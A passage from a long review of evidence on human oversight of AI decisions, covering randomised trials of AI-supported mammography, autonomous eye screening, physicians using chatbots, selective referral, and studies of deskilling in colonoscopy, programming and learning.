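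Another approach is to make people decide before they see the advice. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (2025), cite experiments by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who found in 2021 that this "cognitive forcing" can reduce over-reliance. The first judgement also records what the person thought independently, which makes nominal review easier to detect. But Holmberg and colleagues point out that people then interpret the AI's output starting from their own prediction. If that prediction is wrong, they may reject correct advice, so reducing over-reliance can increase under-reliance.

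Deciding first also takes time in every case but helps only when the AI is wrong. Suppose that an independent judgement takes 30 seconds and lowers the share of AI errors that a reviewer accepts from 40 to 30 per cent. If the AI errs in 5 per cent of 10,000 cases, the reviewer works an extra 83 hours to prevent 50 errors, or 100 minutes per error. That might be worthwhile for missed cancers but not for misfiled invoices. The calculation also assumes that the employer provides the extra hours. If it keeps the old quota, reviewers will have to rush, and time pressure made the developers in Padmakumar and colleagues' study rely on AI more.

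## Trials that compare more and less human involvement

Experiments with planted errors show how reviewers fail, but investigators have to compare different levels of human review side by side to learn which leads to better outcomes for the people served. Most trials that do this are in medicine, and some of the largest are in breast screening.

### One radiologist instead of two

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The readers could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the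 software also marked suspicious areas, but the investigators told readers to study the images before switching on the marks at the end.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported this rate after two years.

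| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists in the AI group did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 76 more cancers. They recalled 83 more women in total, but only about seven more women without cancer.

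The investigators set the test in advance: AI-supported reading would count as "non-inferior" if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 per cent higher. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. This result meets the test but does not establish a reduction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless presented the 12 per cent difference as a reduction. The result is reassuring on non-maleficence, because removing the second reader from about nine examinations in ten did not noticeably increase the number of cancers that screening missed.

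The case from beneficence is less complete. Screening can find cancers that would never have caused symptoms, which leads to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez notes that MASAI's endpoints included neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. The rates above correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, so the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The remaining 65 may be cancers that double reading would have caught at the next round, or some may be overdiagnosis. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Hernström and colleagues also found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the kind most likely to be harmless. These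 findings are fairly good evidence against overdiagnosis, but later screening rounds would be a better test.

MASAI also changed two things at once, by removing a reader and adding software. It had no group with one radiologist and no AI, so it shows only that this software could replace second readers, not that second readers are useless. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of screening, and less experienced readers might rely more heavily on a low score. Most importantly, at least one radiologist read every woman's images, so the trial supports reducing human involvement in screening but not eliminating it.

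### Examinations that no radiologist reads

The Spanish trial went further by letting software clear low-risk examinations on its own. According to *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, this cut radiologists' workload by 63.6 per cent and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised the recall rate by 14.8 per cent, too much to count as non-inferior. Both increases occurred with ordinary digital mammograms, while detection and recalls stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast.

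An examination that the software clears cannot lead to a recall, so automatic clearing can only lower the number of recalls and the number of cancers found. The increases in both came from the examinations that two radiologists still read with AI support. The overall result therefore shows that automatic clearing and AI-supported reading together found more cancers, but not how many cancers the software wrongly cleared.

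A Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD comes closer to isolating what a human adds. Two radiologists and an AI system each read 55,581 examinations, so the investigators could work out what different combinations would have found. Sossavi and colleagues give the results:

| Who reads | Cancers found per 1,000 | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 4.43 | 1.55% |
| AI and one radiologist | 4.70 | 2.80% |
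| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 2.93% |
| AI and two radiologists | 4.84 | 3.10% |

AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists and recalled roughly half as many women. AI with one radiologist found 0.27 more cancers per 1,000 women than AI alone but recalled 12.5 more women per 1,000, or about 46 extra recalls for each extra cancer found. On these figures, adding the radiologist is justified only if a missed cancer is considered more than about 46 times as bad as a needless recall, which is a value judgment that can't be derived from accuracy figures.

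Radiologists read every examination in the study, and disagreements went to a consensus meeting, so these figures do not describe women screened by software alone. Sossavi and colleagues treat the AI-only result as a technical benchmark with no direct equivalent in clinical practice and exclude it from their pooled analysis.

### Eye examinations without a specialist

Autonomous diagnosis has a longer history in eye care. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at ten primary-care sites photographed patients' eyes after brief training, and the software determined who needed to see a specialist. Among 819 patients with usable results, it detected 87.2 per cent of those with more than mild disease and correctly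 cleared 90.7 per cent of the rest. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI it had allowed to work without a clinician interpreting the images.

The trial compared the software with an expert reading centre, but many patients would otherwise see no expert. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as guidelines recommend. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Wolf, Channa and colleagues therefore measured whether patients were examined at all. They randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI examination during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye-care provider. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22 per cent of those referred.

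The AI reported disease in 25 of the 81 young people it examined, and 16 of those 25 (64 per cent) saw an eye-care provider within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22 per cent in the referral group, but the comparison is biased in the AI's favour because the 25 patients already had an abnormal result to worry about. A retina specialist's review put the software's specificity at 78.9 per cent, which implies that about 15 of the 25 results were false alarms. The other ten or so patients probably did have the disease, whereas the 18 completed examinations in the referral group found none. Requiring a specialist to examine everyone would have spared some families a needless appointment but left most of the group unexamined.

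Human checking can also reduce attendance at referral appointments by making patients wait for their results. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Rwandan trial in which AI identified 275 patients who needed a referral. The investigators told some of them immediately and told the others only after a human had graded the images. Of those told immediately, 51.5 per cent went to their referral appointment, compared with 39.6 per cent of those who had to wait (p = 0.048). The difference may be due more to the delay than to the human involvement, and attendance might be just as high if a human graded the images while the patient was still in the clinic.

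Six patients in the 2018 trial had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. The software did not flag them because it was not designed to. A specialist examining the same eyes for retinopathy might have noticed. Software that replaces a specialist can therefore outperform doctors at detecting retinopathy and still leave patients less protected against other diseases, a loss that retinopathy figures do not measure.

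### Physicians with a chatbot, and the chatbot alone

Diagnosing from a patient's history is much more open-ended than reading a scan, and an early trial suggested that doctors gained little from AI on this task even when the AI was very good at it. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group had written each answer scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

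Several features of the trial probably widened the gap. The researchers had refined the prompt they used when testing GPT-4 alone, whereas 29 of the 50 physicians used chatbots less than once a month or had barely tried them. The scoring also rewarded complete lists of evidence, which a chatbot writes in seconds but a doctor with ten minutes per case may not bother to finish. Clinicians had also already talked to the patients, examined them and picked out the relevant facts. Goh and colleagues warn against reading the result as support for diagnosis without a physician.

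Later trials found more benefit from combining doctors with AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions about what to do for a patient, which often have no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, and about as high as GPT-4 alone. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) tested a version of GPT-4 customised for collaboration. The doctor and the chatbot each assessed the case, and the chatbot then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors averaged 85 per cent when they saw the chatbot's assessment first and 82 per cent when they gave their own first, compared with 75 per cent for doctors using conventional resources. The chatbot alone scored 90 per cent, which was not significantly higher than the score of either group that worked with it.

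*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a system built on a newer model, Llama 4. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing the system's answer and the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, and only one physician did worse with the system than without it. But the published counts imply that the system was right in 87.5 per cent of the same decisions, so the physicians would still have done about five points better by accepting all its answers.

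That gap is much smaller than the 16 points in the first trial, but the tests differ too much to attribute the difference to the newer model. The Llama 4 trial used multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks, some of which the model may have seen in training. On open-ended questions from recent case reports, which it could not have seen, the same system got 62.2 per cent right. A hospital that required doctors always to defer to the model because of its multiple-choice score could harm patients with unusual conditions. Llama 4 and GPT-4 are also far behind the models available at the end of 2026. A better model might raise doctors' scores, but it would widen the gap if they kept rejecting its correct answers as often.

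### When the combination beats its better half

A person using AI may do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, and these comparisons are easy to confuse. Comparing doctors with and without AI shows whether the tool helps doctors, while comparing doctors who use AI with the AI alone shows whether patients benefit from the doctor's involvement.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 measured effects from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone. But they did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

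The average combines results that differed greatly by type of task and by whether people or the AI were better at it alone. Combinations lost performance on tasks that involved deciding between options, and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating content, such as text or images. They also tended to outperform both people alone and the AI alone where people were better than the AI, and to fall short where the AI was better. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI has got it wrong. The weaker results where the AI was better fit Bainbridge's worry that monitoring a superior machine is an "impossible task".

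If that pattern holds, human review will go from helping to hurting on more tasks as AI improves. But nobody randomly assigned tasks to have a stronger human or a stronger AI, so the tasks may differ in other ways. The results also varied widely between experiments. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) cites the meta-analysis as a caution against assuming that human-AI combinations will work well, which is weaker than a finding that they will not. Most experiments also gave people an AI's answer on every case, which is only one way to divide the work.

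A later synthesis limited to medicine, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also found that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone in studies that tested both. Adding the model improved the quality of clinical documents, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26 to 36 per cent. These error rates are a strong reason to have someone check the documents, though the synthesis gives less reason to check every diagnosis.

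### Correct advice that experts reject

In the dermatology trial, physicians lost more correct decisions by relying on the system too little than by relying on it too much. In 171 decisions the physician was wrong at first and the system was right, and the physicians switched to its answer in 110, missing 61 correct answers. In 48 decisions the physician was right at first and the system was wrong, and the physicians kept their own answer in 31, giving up 17 correct answers. If they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the system had it, they would have been right 94 per cent of the time, compared with the system's 87.5 per cent.

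A policy of always deferring to the system would lose what the physicians could contribute. But most of the avoidable errors came from rejecting good advice, so warning physicians to be more sceptical could easily have made matters worse. When they were shown a source and thought it supported the system's answer, they accepted correct advice much more often, but they also gave up their own correct answers more often.

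Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) examined how radiologists weigh such advice in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They varied whether professional radiologists saw AI predictions and whether they saw contextual information about the patient, such as the clinical history. The contextual information improved diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not consistently do so, because the radiologists made two mistakes in using them.

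The radiologists made two mistakes: they gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated it as if it were independent of that judgement. Suppose a radiologist and the software both react to the same faint shadow. The software's agreement then adds little information, but she may take it as a second piece of evidence and become too confident. A radiologist who makes both mistakes will resist the AI when it could have corrected her and feel reassured by it when they are both wrong.

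Such under-reliance also conflicts with non-maleficence, although dismissing a correct warning from the AI looks less like a failure of oversight than accepting a false reassurance. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a case should usually go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist using AI.

### Sending only some cases to people

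Under selective referral, people review only the cases that the software classifies with low confidence. This can work better than having people review everything. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports a German test on past mammograms. The AI alone detected 84.6 per cent of cancers and correctly cleared 91.3 per cent of healthy women, compared with 87.2 and 93.4 per cent for the average radiologist. Referring the uncertain examinations to radiologists raised the figures to 89.8 and 94.4 per cent, higher than either achieved alone.

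Across the triage studies that Sossavi and colleagues pooled, cancer detection was about the same as with conventional reading (a ratio of 1.02, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.98 to 1.07), recalls fell by 11 per cent, and radiologists did 44 to 70 per cent fewer initial readings. In an American simulation of 26,540 examinations, letting software clear the lowest-risk ones would have avoided about 190 recalls and missed one cancer that the radiologists had found. Most of this evidence comes from simulations using old examinations, which assume that radiologists would read the remaining cases as they did before. A radiologist who knows that software has removed the easy cases may recall more women.

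Selective referral also works for chest X-rays. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found that software could handle an average of about 42 per cent of images without a human, and detected 97.8 per cent of abnormal ones. The share ranged from 15 to almost 100 per cent between studies, mainly because some tested the general population and others tested groups with more disease, so a hospital cannot simply copy another hospital's threshold.

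A screening programme also has to keep checking an AI system's threshold after setting it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 past examinations from Britain's National Health Service, where it detected more cancers than the first human reader. When the investigators ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the new examinations differed from the old ones. Had the system been clearing women on its own, the miscalibrated threshold could have affected thousands of them before anyone noticed. People who no longer read every image therefore still need to monitor the system, for example by reading a random sample of cleared cases and watching for changes in the recall rate.

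AI can also direct more human attention to a case. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the British GEMINI study, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a third settled disagreements. If they decided against a recall but the AI recommended it, two or three senior readers reviewed the case. This keeps the initial human readings independent and uses the AI to catch what they missed. It saves no labour, so it suits a programme where missed cancers are a greater concern than a shortage of radiologists.

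### Choices that accuracy does not settle

Patients may care whether a person or software reads their images, even if both would be equally accurate. MASAI's investigators described the trial in invitation letters and text messages, and let women opt out when they came for screening. Only 172 of 106,106 women opted out. The others may have been content with AI-supported reading, or few of them may have read the letter. Their participation is not evidence that they would accept reading by software alone, because a radiologist read every woman's images.

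Wolf and colleagues asked their young patients more directly. After the AI examination, 85 per cent said they were likely to choose AI next time and 57 per cent said the same of an eye-care provider, so at least two-fifths were open to either. A clinic could respect both preferences by offering the AI examination on the spot and a referral to anyone who wanted one. This would keep nearly all the benefit found in the trial and let patients decide for themselves.

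Cases that no human sees also raise a problem of accountability. In the GEMINI study, a clinician met the women the programme recalled after the AI intervened and told them that the software had detected something. A woman whom software clears has no such meeting, and she learns of a mistake only if a cancer appears later. If the programme's record shows that it misses fewer cancers than two radiologists would, that is a good reason to use the software, but she is still entitled to ask who set the threshold that cleared her and whether anyone was checking that it still worked.

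## Studies of what happens to human skill

Screening trials measure how well radiologists and software perform together. A radiologist's own skill could decline for years without affecting those results, as long as the software kept working. To detect deskilling, researchers have to test people without AI before and after a period of using it. Ideally they also test a comparison group that never used it, because performance can change for other reasons, such as trainees improving with time or a department starting to see different patients.

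Performance with AI is a poor guide to what people can do alone. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game in which they tried to hold as many of 64 discs as possible. Those with AI help finished with 27.3 discs on average, compared with 21.5 for those without, but they had no reliable advantage in later rounds without AI. People who did better with AI tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31). An employer who tracks only output would miss this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes the same point about usage data from AI systems, which cover far more people than any experiment but don't record what those people learn.

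### A fall in detection in Poland

Colonoscopy suits research on deskilling because it has an established measure of skill. An endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The measure is her adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. Higher rates mean fewer later cancers and deaths. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots on the live video.

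*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of this AI software. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 for a trial, then used it in some colonoscopies and not others, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

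The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, stayed almost the same (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). The endoscopists found cancer in six patients before and eight after. Those counts are too small to rule out serious harm, but they suggest that most of the missed adenomas were less dangerous.

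All four centres adopted the software, so the study had no group of endoscopists who carried on without it, and anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall in detection. Zhou is most concerned that the patients differed. One difference strengthens the finding. Men have more adenomas, and their share of the patients rose from 38 to 45 per cent, so detection should have risen. A more serious problem is that, as Zhou notes, the paper doesn't make clear whether the later patients were randomly assigned to unassisted examinations. If staff steered patients who seemed likely to have adenomas towards the software, there would have been fewer adenomas to find in the unassisted group.

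The paper also didn't report how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, and a hurried examination finds less. If they hurried because they had got used to the software, that would be an effect of AI, but on their habits rather than their skill. Detection was also low from the start compared with the American target of 35 per cent, so the result may not apply to doctors who find more.

The study prompted several letters to the journal, including *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov suggested a mechanism. An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues had found that endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used detection software. Levartovsky and Kopylov inferred that doctors wait for the software's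 marks when they should be searching. This is a plausible account of what doctors do while the software is on, but nobody has shown that they keep searching less when it is off.

Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their work was "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials. They added that the effect, if real, may have inflated estimates of AI's benefit. Suppose endoscopists find adenomas in 28 per cent of patients before they ever use AI. After they start using it, they find them in 32 per cent of patients with AI and 22 per cent without it. A trial comparing their assisted and unassisted examinations at that stage would show a gain of 10 percentage points, although the detection rate with AI is only 4 points higher than the original rate.

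### No lasting change in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before and while they used detection software, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. When the study of Norwegian endoscopists began, seven of them had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more. The outcome was the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) 5 millimetres or larger.

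| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7 endoscopists) | 31.9% of 678 | 39.5% of 651 | 36.3% of 476 |
| Experienced (6 endoscopists) | 28.3% of 1,075 | 26.7% of 1,088 | 27.2% of 1,045 |

The less experienced group found significantly more polyps while they had the software. Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the periods before and after they used it, so Pedersen and colleagues observed neither deskilling nor lasting improvement.

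The less experienced group's detection rate looks higher after AI than before, but this is probably because different people did most of the colonoscopies. Three of the seven endoscopists did only 14, 17 and 25 in the last phase, and they had been among the four with the lowest detection rates at the start. If everyone had done the same share of the group's colonoscopies as in the first phase, the final rate would have been about 30 per cent. In the researchers' statistical model, which allows for differences between endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before (odds ratio 1.03, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).

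That interval is wide. For the experienced group, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), which is compatible with a true rate after AI of about 23 to 31 per cent. The study therefore gives some evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, where the odds ratio was 0.69, but it could easily have missed a smaller loss. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 35 per cent. The standard formula for comparing two separate sets of patients requires about twice that number, which neither group reached.

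Both studies could be right, because they measured different periods and different outcomes. The Polish endoscopists did their unassisted examinations while still using AI in others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the software is gone. The Polish measure counted adenomas of any size, confirmed in the laboratory, while the Norwegian one left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres and relied on the endoscopist's estimate of size. If endoscopists first lose the habit of spotting tiny growths, only the Polish study would have detected the loss.

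The experienced Norwegians may also have had little opportunity to become dependent. They found no more polyps with the software than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked it and used it half-heartedly, in which case they would have kept practising their own skills. Among the less experienced, the improvement normally expected of trainees could have hidden a loss of skill, since almost a year and a half passed on average between their first-phase and last-phase examinations. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether they improved less than they would have without AI.

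The longest follow-up, by Okumura and colleagues, lasted three years at a single centre and covered more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, reports that detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients beforehand improved even in unassisted examinations, while those who had found fewer stayed the same. The editorial calls this reassuring but notes that some of the investigators had developed the software and that none of the endoscopists were classed as beginners. Pedersen and colleagues add that people may simply have improved over three years. On the available evidence, detection software may cause a modest loss of skill in some experienced doctors while they are using it, but there is no good evidence that the loss is permanent.

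### Learning to program with an assistant

Deskilling takes months to study, but researchers can test upskilling inhibition in an afternoon by giving people something new to learn. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. All had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

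Programmers who used AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz than those who didn't (p = 0.010), and they did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

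| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
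| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The programmers who had the AI write everything finished less than five minutes sooner than those who asked it to explain, and learned far less. Those who relied on it to fix their code did worst and were the slowest. The groups were very small, and people chose how to use the AI, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with. The assistant also answered only when someone typed a question. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more, because they need fewer questions and so give people less reason to think about the task.

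A similar experiment measured how long the gap lasts. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students did a programming assignment with AI and 26 did it without. The AI users got better marks for the assignment (89 against 69 per cent) but remembered less about it immediately afterwards (41 against 53 per cent) and two days later (39 against 52 per cent). Both groups forgot at about the same rate, but the AI users had learned less to begin with, so a refresher course that only reminds people of what they once knew would not be enough.

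### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the main experiment, participants worked through 11 fraction problems, and half of the participants had a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 71 per cent of these and the comparison group 77 per cent (p = 0.019). In a reading test with 168 people, the AI group answered 76 per cent of questions correctly and the comparison group 89 per cent. The AI group also skipped more questions (8 per cent against 1 per cent).

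An earlier version of the fractions experiment found a larger gap, 57 against 74 per cent, but its screening was flawed. It excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and weak participants could pass if the AI gave them the answers. The main experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank to six points, and the difference in skipped questions was no longer significant.

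People don't forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes, so the effect that Liu and colleagues found probably has other causes. The comparison group had practised alone on 11 more problems, and the AI group may have resented losing the assistant halfway through. Participants also earned nothing for correct answers. In the terms that Margondai and colleagues use for the capacity to take back control, the experiments reflect a person's present readiness to think more than her underlying competence. Readiness still matters at work, because a reviewer who has just accepted a run of AI answers may be less willing to work through a hard case when the AI fails. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

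The loss was concentrated among those who asked the AI for answers. They made up 61 per cent of the AI group and solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the comparison group. Participants again chose how to use the AI, but all the groups had done about equally well on the initial test, which makes it less likely that the answer-seekers were just worse at fractions.

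### AI that withholds the answer

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* reports a field experiment that assigned nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey to practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave hints prepared by teachers, or without AI. Compared with the students who had no AI, the chatbot group got 48 per cent better grades on the practice problems and the tutor group got 127 per cent better grades. When the students took an exam without AI, the chatbot group did 17 per cent worse than those who had never had access. The tutor's safeguards largely removed this harm.

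The tutoring version made students much better at practice but left their skill roughly where it would have been without AI. A school that judged it by practice grades would greatly overestimate its value. Still, the comparison shows that the tool's design, not only the user's character, affects how much people learn.

Other experiments have found gains in learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards. A week later their advantage was 3.9 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Cheating may also explain some of the immediate gain, since more of the AI group admitted breaking the test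 rules, and excluding everyone who did roughly halved the effect. But Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other studies, which showed an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29).

Most of these undergraduates used AI to explain things. The few who only had it write for them handed in highly rated essays, but lost this advantage when they wrote without AI a week later. Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that steered randomly chosen people towards using the same AI as a tutor. In four, measures such as withholding answers or requiring learners to take notes raised later test scores. In one of the other two, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot, but their exam results did not improve.

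Participants' goals may explain much of the disagreement between these experiments. Contractor and Reyes told students to learn the topic and rewarded them for test scores. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid everyone the same. Most jobs are closer to the second arrangement. An employer who wants AI to teach junior staff will probably have to give them time and a reason to learn, because a deadline encourages them to have the AI write the answer.

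In a study of about 100 law students, those who had used AI to combine legal sources did better on a later analysis that everyone wrote without it. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* presents this as a sign that AI had strengthened their independent reasoning. But the later task built on the earlier one, so the AI users may have done better only because they started from better material. Testing the students on an unrelated problem would have distinguished the two explanations.

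### Patients, trainees and reviewers

If detection software does cause the loss seen in Poland, its overall effect on patients depends on how often their doctors work without it. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which software raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent, a gain of 8 points. If endoscopists gain 8 points with the software and lose 6 without it, patients as a group benefit unless more than 57 per cent of examinations are unassisted. But Budzyń and colleagues warned that the 8-point gain may be inflated. If doctors in the trials' comparison groups had already lost 6 points, the true gain would be only 2, and patients would be worse off once more than a quarter of examinations were unassisted. These figures come from different places and are only a rough guide. Some hospitals have seen no gain. Zhou's own hospital found adenomas in 40.1 per cent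 of patients with the software and 41.8 per cent without it, and stopped using it.

A good average can hide worse care during breakdowns, as in Gan and Gan's model, so non-maleficence may still require a minimum standard of unaided skill. People who lose skill may also become less able to notice when working software is wrong, but researchers have barely studied this. Most experiments test whether people can do the task themselves. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds no test of whether people could still check AI output some time after they stopped using AI. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes a month-long study in which talking to an AI helped people judge whether claims were true, but their accuracy on new claims without it fell over the four weeks. This is worrying for anyone who relies on human reviewers, but the study had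 no comparison group, and people may just have grown tired of it.

The programming results most clearly support the worry about explicability. Shen and Tamkin chose quiz questions on concepts, reading code and finding errors because people need those skills to supervise AI-written code. Their participants finished with working code, but many could not have explained it well to a colleague or said why it failed if it did, so they could not properly answer for the software.

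It matters for autonomy whether people know what they are giving up when they use AI. In Shen and Tamkin's study, participants who used AI rated their own learning lower than those who did not, so they had some awareness of the loss. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students who had studied without AI thought it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 points, more than six times its actual effect. Students who had been allowed to use AI guessed its effect fairly accurately. A trainee who greatly overestimates how much AI will teach her is not making an informed choice when she gives it her work.

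This harm to skills is greater for trainees than for their seniors, who learned the job before AI arrived. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar divide among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among those linked to elite student competitions. The study is observational, and the elite competitions, which ban AI, may have selected people who had used it well. If AI helps people who are already skilled and holds back those who are less skilled, equal access to it will widen the gap between them.

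Keeping AI away from trainees would mean worse examinations for their patients. In Norway, the software helped the less experienced endoscopists find polyps in an extra 7.6 per cent of examinations, or about one patient in 13, and Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving it to trainees first. Those patients have a strong claim to the better examination, but patients ten years from now, who cannot speak for themselves today, also have a claim to doctors who can work when the software fails. A training programme can help both groups by having trainees search first without the software and then again with it, although this lengthens the examination.

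### When a skill can go

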